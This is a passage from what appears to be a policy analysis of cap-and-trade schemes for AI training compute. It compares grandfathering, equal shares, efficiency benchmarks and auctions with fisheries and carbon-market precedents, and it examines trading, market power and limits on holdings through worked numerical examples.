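An independent body could recommend a cap, and the government could have to publish its reasons for choosing a higher one. Britain has tested something close to this with fishing limits. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had set their positions above the main scientific advice for 18 fish stocks in 2026, and explained that some were badly depleted species that boats catch by accident while fishing for others. Cefas, a government science agency, checks the final limits against the advice and publishes the results every year. Oceanographic's *Against the evidence* reports that 58 per cent of the limits for 2026 exceeded the advice, the sixth year in a row that more than half had done so.

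Publishing reasons is therefore not enough, at least when nobody can enforce the advice. FISHBIO's *Government warned over flagship post-Brexit fisheries law* quotes Toby Perkins, chair of a parliamentary environment committee, as saying a court case had shown that the law could not hold ministers to account. Some of the published reasons are sound. If the limit for a rare species is zero, boats that catch a few by accident may have to stop fishing for everything else. But someone can always find a reason for an exception, and a compute regulator would hear about an important medical model or a foreign competitor every year.

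The European record is somewhat more encouraging. After the EU committed in law to end overfishing by 2020, the share of catch limits set above scientific advice fell from 71 to 24 per cent, although the EU missed the deadline. Secrecy probably slowed this progress. According to ClientEarth, the European Ombudsman found in 2019 that the Council of ministers' lack of openness was maladministration, and the Council still has not followed the recommendation to publish its documents promptly.

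GEOMAR's researchers would go further and have an independent institution, as free from politics as a central bank, set maximum catches that ministers could not exceed. Zimmermann and his co-authors call this undemocratic, because scientists have no mandate from voters and many of the choices are not scientific. Science can't determine whether a longer recovery of fish stocks is worth accepting to keep more fishing companies in business.

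The same is true of deciding how much faster AI should be allowed to improve. That objection would be answered if elected politicians set r and a technical body only measured g. This arrangement is closer to the American fisheries law than to a central bank with wide discretion. To withstand lobbying, the technical body would need its own data, published methods and staff who did not expect to work for a licensee next.

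### Automatic cuts and cancelled allowances

Few people foresaw the recession, so better data and firmer advice would not have prevented Europe's second surplus. A regulator therefore also needs a way to correct a cap that turns out to be too high. One option is to base next year's cap on this year's cap or this year's verified use, whichever is lower. If licensees used 10,000 of 13,000 allowances and r/g was two thirds, the next cap would be about 6,670 instead of about 8,670.

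An automatic cut would give licensees a reason to use up their allowances. To protect the next cap, the five would have to find work for about 240,000 more H100s running all year. This would cost $4.2 billion at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H100, which is a lot to spend on useless computation but less of a deterrent if the computation trains better models. The cut could therefore increase training in the year before it took effect.

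Ellerman and Buchner's net ratio could limit such cuts to clear cases. In the compliance year described earlier, B and E had 120 allowances to spare between them and A was 100 short, leaving a net surplus of 20. The ratio was therefore 20/120, or about 0.17, which suggests the scheme is working. If all five licensees had allowances left over, the ratio would be 1. The law could require a cut only when the ratio was above 0.6 and the net surplus exceeded, say, 5 per cent of the cap. A single company that used less compute because it had stopped to fix a safety problem would then be unlikely to trigger a cut.

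The regulator must also decide whether unused allowances expire. Allowances from the first period of Europe's carbon market expired when it ended, so their price fell to zero, but no surplus carried over into the second period. Companies could keep their allowances from the second period, and the surplus depressed prices for years. In the example, if licensees carried 3,000 spare allowances into a year with a cap of 8,000, they would have 11,000 available, and the cap would again not limit anyone.

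Cancelling surplus allowances at the end of the year prevents this, but it also punishes companies that saved some for good reasons. Cancellation is much easier to justify for allowances the government gave away than for those a company bought. The law would have to state the rule before the first allowances were issued. If the regulator announced a cancellation only after a surplus had appeared, licensees would probably go to court, and would certainly try to use the allowances first.

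## Dividing the cap among licensees

A cap of 8,000 allowances limits the five licensees' total use but doesn't set each one's share. How the allowances are divided determines which companies gain and lose, and so which of them will support the scheme. Economists have often treated the division as a purely political question, because companies that can trade will sell allowances to whoever values them most, but *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?* (Lynham, 2013) cites newer research suggesting that it also affects how well a scheme works.

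A regulator can divide a cap by past use, in equal shares, by an efficiency benchmark or by auction. In an international scheme, governments would divide it among countries first. The table shows how many allowances each licensee would get under each method. The last three rows depend on assumptions about the licensees' energy use, bids and nationality.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
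| Use without a limit | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Grandfathering | 3,200 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| Equal shares | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Half by past use, half equally | 2,400 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Energy benchmark | 3,200 | 2,100 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Auction | 3,600 | 2,200 | 1,100 | 800 | 300 |
| Equal shares for two countries | 2,667 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 333 |

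### Past use and equal shares

Grandfathering gives each licensee a fixed fraction of its past use:

A_i = γ × H_i

where A_i is the number of allowances for licensee i, H_i is its use in a base period, and γ is the fraction that fits under the cap. With γ = 0.8, every licensee gives up one fifth. A and B would support this because it preserves their lead. E would have less reason to, since it would stay at an eighth of A's size unless it could buy allowances.

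Equal shares give each licensee the cap divided by the number of licensees, or 1,600 allowances. A and B are then 3,800 short, while C, D and E have 1,800 to spare. If the rules forbid trade, nobody can use the spare allowances, and total use falls to 6,200, a cut of 38 per cent instead of 20. If the rules allow trade, A and B can buy all 1,800, but they have to pay smaller competitors for them. C, D and E would therefore support equal shares. They are the majority of licensees, but A and B do 70 per cent of the training and could probably afford more lobbying.

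Equal shares would also give the five existing licensees a reason to oppose new licences, because a sixth would reduce each quota to 1,333. A company could gain a second share by splitting in two, unless the regulator treated both halves as one licensee.

Lynham compiled a database of 158 large fisheries whose governments had introduced individual transferable quotas by 2004. Past catches determined all of the shares in 54 per cent of them and at least part in 91 per cent. Only 6 per cent relied entirely on equal shares. Governments later revised 41 per cent of the allocations that used past catches, but none of the 11 that used equal shares. This is weak evidence that equal shares would last in AI, because boats in most of those 11 fisheries had similar catch histories, whereas licensee A uses eight times as much compute as licensee E.

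Regulators of the wreckfish fishery in the south-eastern United States combined the two methods, dividing half of the quota in proportion to each participant's catch between 1987 and 1990 and the other half equally. The same rule would leave A and B 2,600 allowances short, C 100 short, and D and E with 700 to spare.

Any method that uses past figures leads to arguments about which years to count. New Zealand let fishermen count their better two of three years. British Columbia's trawl fishery adopted quotas in 1997 based on catches from 1986 to 1989, which angered owners who had arrived since then. In AI, even one year could matter. Suppose E's compute use had grown tenfold since last year while the others' had grown 4.1-fold. If last year's figures were the base, E would get 169 allowances instead of 400.

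The law should define each licensee's entitlement as a percentage of the cap, so that it falls automatically when the cap does. New Zealand tried to reduce some fishing quotas by buying them back at auction, but fishermen asked such high prices that it achieved only about a quarter of the cuts it needed. It then offered fixed prices, threatened to impose reductions, and finally cut everyone's remaining quota.

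### Races to build a baseline

Companies in other industries have rushed to increase their activity during a base period. Negotiations on managing the South Pacific's jack mackerel began in 2006, and the new fisheries organisation decided at the outset that future national quotas would depend on the tonnage of the vessels each member deployed from 2007 to 2009. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Free-for-all decimates fish stocks in the southern Pacific*, fleets from Asia, Europe and Latin America hurried south. The head of a Dutch-based trawler association admitted that its members had gone to stake a claim. He said too many vessels seemed to be going, but a company that waited might have found the fishery closed.

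The association's catches rose from 6,187 tonnes in 2005 to 33,766 in 2006 and 123,523 in 2007, according to the European Union's (2010) report to the organisation's scientists. Its fishing days rose from 44 in 2005 to 401 in 2007. In 2009 the boats fished slightly more days than in 2007 but caught a third less per day. Scientists estimate that the stock shrank by 63 per cent between 2006 and 2011. The race for quotas was only part of the cause, since the area was also one of the few that boats could still enter freely.

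Manufacturers have behaved similarly. A 2016 international agreement limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate, and made 2020 to 2022 the base period for China. CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) reports that some Chinese producers hurried to build HFC plants before the period began to compete for larger quotas. China froze production capacity for five common HFCs in December 2021, two years before it had to, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. By then, two of the three base years were almost over. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth* reports that the country's consumption in 2023 was only 85 per cent of its baseline. The rush to build plants may not be the only reason.

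People do not always race to invest in order to win larger individual quotas. A witness at a Canadian parliamentary hearing (openparliament.ca) could not recall fishermen investing in boats for this purpose. He thought it would have been too risky, presumably because a fisherman who misjudged the rules would be left with an expensive boat and a small quota.

An AI developer would take less of a risk, because the extra training also improves its models. If the regulator fixes a cap K in advance and divides it by shares of base-year use, each additional unit of use earns a licensee approximately

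(K/S) × (1 − s_i)

additional allowances a year, where S is total use in the base year and s_i is the licensee's share of it. For E, which has 5 per cent of total use, this comes to 0.76. For A, with 40 per cent, it is 0.48. One allowance's worth of compute costs about $1.4 million at the rental price of $2 per H100-hour assumed earlier. If allowances later sold for $1 million each, E would recover that cost in less than two years and still have the better model.

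If all five licensees raised their use by 30 per cent to get larger quotas, their shares would not change and none would get a larger quota. But the scheme, which is intended to limit training, would have caused them to do an extra 3 × 10^27 FLOP of it.

A base year that ended before anyone proposed the scheme would prevent the race. An early base year works better for dividing a cap than for setting one, because out-of-date figures can still determine percentage shares. Fast-growing companies would lose out, as E does in the example above, and may need extra allowances from a reserve. The regulator must also make sure that later compute use can't increase a company's share. From 1985 to 1987, Icelandic boat owners could switch temporarily from quotas to limits on fishing effort, catch more fish, and use the higher catch to claim a larger quota.

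### Bornstein and Bedi's efficiency benchmark

Grandfathering also penalises companies that became efficient early, because their past use is low. Many carbon markets therefore give factories allowances according to what they produce. Bornstein and Bedi state the rule as

A_i = O_i × B × C_i

where O_i is a company's output, B is a benchmark for how much pollution each unit of output should cause, and C_i is an assistance factor, normally 1. For a steelmaker, O_i is tonnes of steel and B is tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. Some schemes set B at the level of the cleanest tenth of producers, so a cleaner plant has allowances left to sell. The regulator can raise C_i to discourage a company from moving abroad, or lower it to punish past violations or monopolistic behaviour.

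In their proposal for AI, output is the number of operations a company performs, and the benchmark is the energy each operation should take. Allowances are therefore units of power. A company that needs E_i per operation can perform

F_i = A_i/E_i = O_i × C_i × B/E_i

operations. One that uses exactly the benchmark amount of energy can continue as before. One that uses a quarter more must cut its operations by a fifth or buy allowances.

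The proposal, which aims to save energy and widen access, covers only inference for consumers. Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all AI compute would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". They reject equal shares because a company like OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would have to turn many of them away.

The benchmark row in the table applies their formula to training anyway. It assumes that D and E meet the benchmark, that A and C perform 80 per cent as many operations per unit of energy, and that B performs 70 per cent as many. The allocations add up to 8,000 only because these percentages were chosen to make them do so. If all five licensees doubled their output, the formula would allow 16,000. The regulator could scale every allocation down to fit the cap, but a licensee could then take allowances from the others by training more, so licensees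 would again compete to build a baseline.

The benchmark is also wrong for a training quota because it rewards energy-efficient chips, which lower electricity bills and emissions but do not make the resulting model safer. Defining output as capability would be worse, because the developers with the most powerful models would get the most compute. The assistance factor is the part best suited to training, and a regulator could tie it to safety tests. It would then work much like Christoph's safety multiplier, except that it would change how many allowances a developer receives instead of how many it owes.

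### The proof that computation falls

Bornstein and Bedi say their scheme provably reduces computation. In their model, a company chooses the number of operations x that maximises

u = −x^(−k) − ax

where the first term represents the model's error, which shrinks as x grows, a is the cost of an operation, and k measures how quickly the error shrinks. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Under cap-and-trade, the company can also sell permission for y operations at a price b, or buy it if y is negative, provided that x + y does not exceed F_i. The best choice becomes

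x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller whenever b is positive, because each operation the company performs is one it can't sell. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company performs 10 units of computation without the scheme and 7.07 when b = 0.01.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that allowances have a positive price, which is the result a cap is supposed to produce, and doesn't show that anyone would buy them. F_i, the allowances given to company i, does not appear in the answer, so the company would cut its use to 7.07 units whether the regulator gave it allowances for five units or five million. If five identical companies each held allowances for 10 units, all five would want to sell 2.93 and none would want to buy. The price would drop to zero, and each company would go back to using 10 units.

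In a model with a working market, the reduction in use would instead come from the regulator issuing fewer allowances than the companies wanted. If the five companies held allowances for 8 units each, the price would settle at about 0.0056 and each would use 8.

The benchmark formula creates another problem. The proof treats F_i as fixed, but under the formula it grows with output. If output means the company's current operations, performing one more also earns it permission for C_i × B/E_i operations. The effective cost of an operation is then

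a + b × (1 − C_i × B/E_i)

For a company that beats the benchmark, this is lower than a, so the company will compute more than it would with no scheme. If C_i × B/E_i is 1.25 and the other values are as before, it will perform about 11.5 units instead of 10. Bornstein and Bedi mention Europe's practice of averaging output over two years. Averaging would delay and probably weaken the reward for computing more, but would not remove it.

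### Windfall profits and auctions

The number of free allowances a company receives affects its profits. In Europe, many companies received more free carbon allowances than they needed and made over €25 billion between 2008 and 2015 by selling the surplus, according to *The EU Emission Trading System* (2020) by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. Companies can also profit from the free allowances they use. A power station could sell a free allowance at the market price instead of using it, so it may charge customers as if it had bought the allowance.

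A compute quota could produce similar windfalls. At an assumed price of $1 million per allowance, grandfathering would give the five licensees allowances worth $8 billion a year, including $3.2 billion for A. Equal shares would let E sell 1,100 allowances for $1.1 billion, more than the roughly $700 million it spends on its own training compute.

In an auction, the government would get this money instead. The regulator would invite bids and set the price at which total demand equals the cap. The auction row in the table assumes that at $1 million each, A would buy 3,600 allowances, B 2,200, C 1,100, D 800 and E 300. Nobody could gain from racing to build a baseline, and a new company could bid on the same terms as an old one. But the allowances would go to the developers that expected to profit most from them, who might not be the most careful. Unless the rules limited holdings, a rich company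 might also buy more allowances than it needed, to keep them from rivals.

Europe has moved slowly towards auctions. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020) found that auctioning had become the default method, but over 40 per cent of allowances were still free. Governments give free allowances to industries that might otherwise move abroad. EUbusiness reports that the industries on the protected list produced more than 90 per cent of the EU's industrial emissions and that all of them could keep their full free allocation. AI developers would also argue that they might move abroad, and Bornstein and Bedi accept this as a reason to give allowances away.

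Auctions have a mixed record in fisheries. Governments later revised 25 of the 48 allocations in Lynham's database that used auctions for at least part of the catch, a higher share than for allocations that used past catches. Of those 25, 19 were in Estonia and Russia, which combined auctions with catch history and later revised the whole system. Elsewhere, governments revised 21 per cent of allocations that used auctions and 33 per cent of those that used past catches. Estonia's auctions raised significant revenue, but larger vessels gained at the expense of smaller ones, and the industry pressed the government to end them. In Russia, fishing companies went further into debt, and the auctions may have encouraged illegal fishing.

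Chile uses a more gradual method in some of its fisheries. Each quota lasts ten years and shrinks by a tenth of its original size each year, and the government auctions the amount it takes back. A compute regulator could do the same, starting with free allowances based on past use. With a cap of 8,000, it would auction 800 allowances in the second year, 1,600 in the third, and all 8,000 from the eleventh year on. Existing licensees would have time to adjust, and newcomers could buy allowances at auction without waiting for an existing licensee to sell.

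### Division among states

If several countries shared a cap, each government would receive a national share and divide it among its own developers. A licensee's quota would be

Q_i = K × w × v_i

where w is its country's share of the cap and v_i is its own share of the national total. Suppose A, C and E are in one country and B and D in another, and the two governments insist on half each. The first country's developers want 6,000 allowances and must cut their use by a third. B and D want exactly 4,000 and need not cut at all. The first government would prefer shares based on past use, which would give its developers 4,800. Any country with no frontier developers would get nothing that way, and would probably ask for a share based on population or for some of the auction revenue.

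According to Bailey et al., most regional fisheries organisations divide catches by past catches, the location of the fish or both, and social and economic factors have little influence. They add that allocation schemes have largely failed to stop stocks from being depleted. Oceana's *How smart science stopped a Pacific fishery's collapse* reports that Chile now receives 65 per cent of the recommended jack mackerel catch. Compute has no natural location, since a developer in one country can rent chips in another.

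If a developer is based in one country and its chips are in another, both governments might claim the same compute. Something similar happened in fishing when the South Pacific fisheries organisation set voluntary quotas based on 2010 catches. Russia and Peru both claimed what appeared to be the same 40,000 tonnes of fish, because Peruvian-flagged boats had caught the fish and passed them to a Russian-flagged factory ship. An AI agreement would need a rule for which of the two countries the training counts for, and another for companies that change country. The Center for Public Integrity describes three Greek-owned trawlers that fished under the flag of Vanuatu and so could catch more than a share of the EU's quota would have allowed.

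National governments could also distribute their allowances by different methods. If one auctioned them and the other gave them away, B and D might have to pay billions of dollars for what A received free.

### Reserves for new licensees and the use of revenue

Free allocation leaves nothing for companies that do not yet have a licence. In the Dutch sole and plaice fisheries, where quotas are attached to particular boats, a newcomer has to pay for both a boat and the right to fish. A regulator can hold back part of the cap to make entry easier. In British Columbia's trawl fishery, 80 per cent of the catch went to licensed vessels and 20 per cent was held back for purposes such as regional development and fair treatment of crews. New Zealand sets aside 20 per cent of the quota for each new species for Māori.

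A reserve of 5 per cent would hold 400 allowances and reduce A's grandfathered quota from 3,200 to 3,040 and E's from 400 to 380. A newcomer could use the whole reserve to train forty models of 10^25 FLOP each, but it would provide less than half the compute for one model of 10^27 FLOP. The reserve would therefore help companies enter the licensed market but would not let them challenge A at the frontier. A reserve large enough for one run of 10^27 FLOP would take an eighth of the cap.

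The regulator would have to check that applicants were independent of existing licensees, and limit how long each newcomer could draw on the reserve. It should auction or cancel any allowances newcomers do not use, because if it returned them free to existing licensees, those licensees would gain every time a newcomer failed to get a licence.

Auction revenue could pay for the regulator's inspections and record-keeping. Christoph would spend it on auditors, testing facilities and safety work in countries that lack them, which would give those countries a reason to support the scheme. A government could also return the money to licensees in proportion to their past use, which would make the auction more acceptable to A and B but restore most of the windfall.

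Revenue would also affect how strict a cap the government wanted. In the example, licensees would take 10,000 allowances if they were free and 8,000 at $1 million each. If demand kept falling at that rate, revenue would be highest at a cap of 5,000, when each allowance would sell for $2.5 million and the auction would raise $12.5 billion. A finance ministry would then have a reason to resist licensees' demands for a looser cap, but also to oppose a cap below 5,000.

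## Deciding whether quotas may be traded

After dividing the cap, the regulator has to decide whether licensees may sell allowances to each other. Trading lowers the total cost of meeting the cap, because the companies that lose least by training less do most of the cutting. But it also lets one company use more compute than the regulator allotted it, which matters if the danger comes from the largest training run.

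### How trade lowers the cost of a cap

*Pollution, Property and Prices* (Dales, 1968) proposed "markets in pollution rights". *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) showed that such a market can meet a pollution limit at the lowest total cost.

The argument for trading depends on marginal cost, which for compute is what a company loses by giving up one more unit of training. A company gains by selling an allowance if its marginal cost is below the market price, and by buying one if it is above. Trade continues until every company's marginal cost equals the price. At that point, moving allowances between companies can no longer reduce the total cost.

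Suppose two developers, P and Q, must together give up two units of compute, where a unit is 10^27 FLOP, or 1,000 allowances. Giving up q units costs P 1.5q² and Q 0.5q², in billions of dollars. If each gives up one unit, P loses $1.5 billion and Q loses $0.5 billion, for a total of $2 billion. P's marginal cost is then $3 billion a unit and Q's is $1 billion, so both would gain if P bought allowances from Q. They stop trading when

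3q_P = q_Q, with q_P + q_Q = 2

P therefore gives up half a unit and Q gives up one and a half, so total compute is the same as before the trade. The price is $1.5 billion a unit, or $1.5 million an allowance, so P pays Q $0.75 billion for half a unit. After the payment, the cut costs P $1.125 billion instead of $1.5 billion, and Q $0.375 billion instead of $0.5 billion. The total cost falls to $1.5 billion.

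A tax on compute would also equalise marginal costs. According to *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of pollution pricing, economists showed this for taxes in 1971, a year before Montgomery did so for permits. But unlike a cap, a tax fixes the price of compute and leaves the total uncertain.

### What the five licensees would save

In the auction example, the five licensees would take 10,000 allowances if they were free and 8,000 at $1 million each. If each licensee's demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, including above $1 million, we can estimate what trading would be worth to them after grandfathering.

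| Licensee | Quota | Value of one more allowance ($ million) | Allowances after trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,200 | 2.00 | 3,600 |
| B | 2,400 | 0.75 | 2,200 |
| C | 1,200 | 0.75 | 1,100 |
| D | 800 | 1.00 | 800 |
| E | 400 | 0.50 | 300 |

A buys 400 allowances at $1 million each, 200 from B and 100 each from C and E. The cap costs the five companies about $1.26 billion a year without trade and $1 billion with it. Trade therefore saves them roughly $260 million a year, less than 2 per cent of the roughly $14 billion they would spend on training compute without a cap.

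Trade is worth much more when the initial division matches the companies' needs badly. If each licensee received 1,600 allowances and could not trade, A and B would lose about $8.4 billion a year while C, D and E left allowances unused. Trade would cut the cost to the same $1 billion. Forbidding trade would therefore be fairly cheap if the regulator divided the cap by past use, at least until the companies' needs changed, but expensive if it gave equal shares.

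In theory, if companies can trade allowances, the regulator's initial division doesn't affect how many each company ends up with. *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* (2008) tested this in RECLAIM, a market for air pollution permits in southern California. Officials had assigned plants at random to one of two permit cycles, which made it possible to separate the effect of a plant's allocation from other influences on its emissions. The study found no statistically significant effect of allocation on emissions. This supports the theory, but RECLAIM covered hundreds of plants, and a market with five companies may work differently.

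### The size of the largest run

Trade does no harm if the risk depends only on total compute, just as climate damage depends on total carbon dioxide and not on who emits it. But a risk from frontier AI may depend on how capable the most capable model is, and trade lets one company train a larger model. Without trade, the largest possible training run under the cap is 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, if A uses its whole quota on one model. With the purchases in the table, A could train a model with 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP. If A also bought everything B held, it could reach 5.8 × 10^27, and a company that bought all the quotas under the cap could reach 8 × 10^27.

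These increases in compute would produce smaller increases in capability. If the length of tasks that a model can complete grows with compute as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, A's purchases in the table would let its models complete tasks about 5 per cent longer, and buying the entire cap would let them complete tasks about 50 per cent longer. With methods improving threefold a year, A could achieve the first gain by waiting about six weeks and the second by waiting ten months. Ten months could still matter a great deal if testers and governments needed that time to prepare. A company holding the whole cap would also have no licensed competitors, which is dangerous for other reasons.

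Bornstein and Bedi want academics and small companies to earn money by selling the allowances they save through efficiency. In their market for inference, this spreads the benefits of AI more widely, but the same sales in a market for training compute would move compute from small developers to the leading ones.

Regulators of local pollution have a similar problem. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage anywhere, but waste in a river mainly harms whatever is downstream, so trade can keep total pollution constant while one stretch of the river gets worse. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, models five plants on the Bío-Bío River in Chile, where the waste uses up oxygen in the water. In his formula, a plant's effect on oxygen at a fixed checkpoint is proportional to

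waste / (flow × distance)

where flow is the volume of water that carries the plant's waste and distance is how far the plant is from the checkpoint. If two plants have equal flows, one 6 km away does three times as much harm per kilogram as one 18 km away. Letting them trade kilogram for kilogram could therefore make the water worse.

### Ceilings and unequal exchange rates

The simplest way to prevent companies from concentrating compute in one run is a per-run ceiling that applies however much quota they buy. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, A could use its purchases to train more models but not a larger one. Trade could then help smaller developers. E's quota of 400 allowances is too small to train a model at the ceiling, but E could buy another 600 and train one.

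Pollution regulators sometimes use unequal exchange rates instead, so that a polluter in a sensitive place must buy more than one permit for each unit it emits. A compute regulator could require A, as the largest developer, to buy two allowances for every unit of compute it used beyond its quota. In the example, A would then buy about 200 allowances but could use only 100, so total training would fall slightly below the cap. An exchange rate that gave small buyers more than one unit of compute per allowance would let total training exceed the cap.

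Making the rate depend on the size of the run would be more precise. Suppose a developer owed one allowance for each 10^24 FLOP up to 10^27, and two for each 10^24 beyond that. A's quota of 3,200 would then cover a single run of 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 3.2 × 10^27. Even a company holding all 8,000 allowances could not train a model with more than 4.5 × 10^27. Runs of up to 10^27 FLOP would need no more allowances than before, so developers would have a reason to spread their compute over several models.

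The right rate is hard to determine because nobody can measure how much more dangerous a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP is than two runs of half that size, whereas a river regulator can measure oxygen. A ceiling requires a similar judgement, but only once. The regulator should not try to solve the problem of setting a rate by issuing separate permits for each kind of run, because each kind of permit would have very few traders. Montgomery describes an extreme case, an earlier scheme by the economist Kenneth Arrow with a separate market for each pair of polluter and victim. Each market has one buyer and one seller, so competition cannot set the price.

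### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes combining free trading of permits with the safety multiplier described earlier, so that a developer with better safeguards needs fewer permits for the same run. He compares the multiplier to rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans.

The multiplier gives developers a financial reason to improve safety. At $1 million an allowance, a developer with a multiplier of 1.2 pays $1.2 billion for a run of 10^27 FLOP, and one with a multiplier of 0.8 pays $0.8 billion. The first developer could therefore spend anything less than $400 million on better safeguards and still save money, if those safeguards lowered its multiplier to 0.8. Christoph argues that companies would come to treat safety as a cost they can reduce by investing in it, instead of as a matter of public relations.

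Trade strengthens the incentive to be careful, because a careful developer gets more training out of each allowance and can outbid a careless one. But it also increases total compute. If the careless developer sells 120 allowances to the careful one, the sale reduces the seller's compute by 10^26 FLOP and increases the buyer's by 1.5 × 10^26. The multiplier also does not limit the largest run. If A earned a multiplier of 0.8, its 3,200 allowances would cover a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, as much as it would have used with no cap. Risk weights therefore need to be combined with a ceiling on the size of each run.

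Developers would put heavy pressure on the evaluators, or train their models to do well on the tests, because so much money would depend on each evaluation. Christoph acknowledges that developers may game the scheme or split their work to stay below its thresholds, and that governments could misuse the monitoring to spy on private research. He also concedes that "compute is not harm" and would keep evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses alongside the permits. He answers critics by arguing that an imperfect price is better than none. That is a good argument for pricing carbon, where each tonne avoided helps a little, but it is weaker for a model whose harm might be irreversible, because a developer could pay the price and train it anyway.

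### Market power with five traders

The theory also assumes that no company is large enough to move the price. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) models a market with one company that is. This company decides how many permits to buy or sell, knowing how the price will respond, and many small companies then trade at that price. The large company buys too few permits if it needs more, to keep the price down, and sells too few if it has some to sell, to keep the price up. It has no reason to do either if its original allocation equals what it would hold in a competitive market.

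A's allocation would have to be 3,600 to meet that condition, and the regulator could calculate this only if it knew A's costs. With 3,200, A does best by buying about 333 allowances at $0.96 million each instead of 400 at $1 million. The other companies get a slightly lower price, but the industry as a whole loses only about $7 million a year, so ordinary bargaining power is a minor problem in this example.

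A could do more damage by buying allowances to keep them from its rivals. If it bought 700 instead of 400, the price would rise to about $1.19 million, and the other four would have 7 per cent fewer allowances between them. This would cost A about $240 million, after subtracting the value of the extra training it could do. That is a lot to spend for a small effect, because the rivals start with allowances of their own and need not sell them. A newcomer has none, so hoarding could keep it out altogether. E would also be vulnerable if it wanted to train a model of 10^27 FLOP, because it would need 600 allowances, more than the whole market trades in a normal year.

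Economists disagree about how much such tactics matter in practice. Montero describes the theory that a large company will buy extra permits to raise its competitors' costs, but doubts that the theory can be used to predict who will buy and who will sell. In his example, a large company can influence the prices of both its product and permits. Both prices end up above the competitive level, but two other effects cancel out the company's motive for hoarding. It therefore trades no more permits than it would in a competitive market, so a regulator that looked only for unusual purchases would find nothing wrong.

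Experience with existing permit markets is somewhat reassuring. Four companies received 43 per cent of the permits in the first phase of the American sulphur market, but two studies that Montero reviews found no sign that they manipulated it. The companies later bought heavily, and some also sold large numbers of permits, which a company trying to hold down the price would not do. But neither study compared prices with the companies' marginal costs, and compute allowances are more concentrated than the sulphur permits were, with A and B alone holding 70 per cent.

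People may also learn very little from prices when trades are rare. On the Fox River in Wisconsin, polluters made only one documented trade under a scheme from the early 1980s, although the possible gains seemed large. In RECLAIM, where different buyers paid quite different prices, Kolstad and Wolak found that electricity companies used unusually high permit prices in 2000 and 2001 to justify charging more for power. AI developers could do the same in a thin market. After two expensive trades, all five could cite the prices to the government as evidence that the cap was severely harming the industry. The regulator should therefore publish the price and size of each trade, and who made it.

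### What tradeable fishing quotas have achieved

An individual transferable quota (ITQ) is a tradeable share of a fishery's total allowable catch. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compared 121 fisheries that had adopted ITQs by 2003 with about 11,000 that had not. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below 10 per cent of its historical maximum. By 2003, collapse was about half as common among the ITQ fisheries. They estimated that if all the fisheries had used ITQs since 1970, 9 per cent would have collapsed by 2003 instead of 27 per cent.

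The fisheries that adopted ITQs may already have been healthier or better run. The study compared similar species and regions to help correct for this, but ITQs were not assigned at random. Catch is also an imperfect measure because it falls both when fish disappear and when a regulator sets a strict limit. Above all, ITQs usually combine a scientific limit on the total catch, individual shares and permission to trade, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of trade.

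Melnychuk and colleagues (2012), in *Can Catch Share Fisheries Better Track Management Targets?*, came closer to separating the effect of a cap from the effect of dividing it into shares. Among 345 fish stocks, fleets overexploited 41 per cent of those where regulators limited only fishing effort, 13 per cent of those with a cap on the fleet's total catch, and 9 per cent of those with individual or group shares. Most of the improvement therefore came with the cap. Shares kept catches closer to the cap but did not measurably increase the number of fish.

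Individual shares have a clearer effect on the race to fish. When a whole fleet shares one limit, each crew hurries to catch as much as it can before the season closes. A crew with a guaranteed share can wait for better weather or prices. *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) compared 39 American fisheries before and after they adopted shares, matching each with a similar fishery that did not. It found strong evidence that seasons became longer.

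Individual compute quotas would similarly stop licensees from racing to use up a common cap in January, whether or not the quotas could be traded. But they wouldn't end the race between AI developers. A fish caught in October is worth about as much as one caught in March, whereas a developer that releases a model seven months before its rivals may win their customers. So licensees would still have a reason to use much of their quota early in the year.

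Trade has also concentrated fishing in fewer boats. *Employment and Remuneration Effects of IFQs in the Bering Sea/Aleutian Islands Crab Fisheries* (Abbott, Garber-Yonts and Wilen, 2010) reports that the number of vessels catching red king crab in Bristol Bay fell from 251 to 89 in the first season of tradeable quotas. That was partly the aim, since the fleet had far more boats than it needed. It happened even though the rules let most people own no more than 1 per cent of the quota. Owners pooled their quotas in cooperatives, which could concentrate the catch on a few vessels without anyone buying a larger share.

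A limit on the compute allowances each company owns would fail in the same way if licensees could pool them for a joint training run. The limit would also have to cover how much compute each company uses and how much goes into each run.

### Limits on holdings

Limits on how much fishing quota one company may hold vary greatly. New Zealand sets the limit at 35 per cent for many species and 45 per cent for some deep-water ones. A compute limit would have to be at least 40 per cent, because there are only five licensees and A starts with that share.

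Small differences in the limit have large effects. With a limit of 40 per cent of the cap, A could buy nothing, and trade among the others would save only about $13 million a year. At 42.5 per cent, A could buy 200 allowances and the industry would save $200 million, about three quarters of the possible gain. At 45 per cent, the limit would no longer affect A in this example. A limit a little above the largest existing share therefore keeps most of the benefit of trade while preventing one company from buying up the market.

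The regulator would need to count all the allowances a company controls, including those held by its subsidiaries and any it has options to buy. Companies could use mergers to get around both a holding limit and a complete ban on trade. If A took over E, it would get E's researchers, customers and 400 allowances. The law could require a merged company to give up any allowances above the limit for the regulator to auction.

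### Leasing without permanent sales

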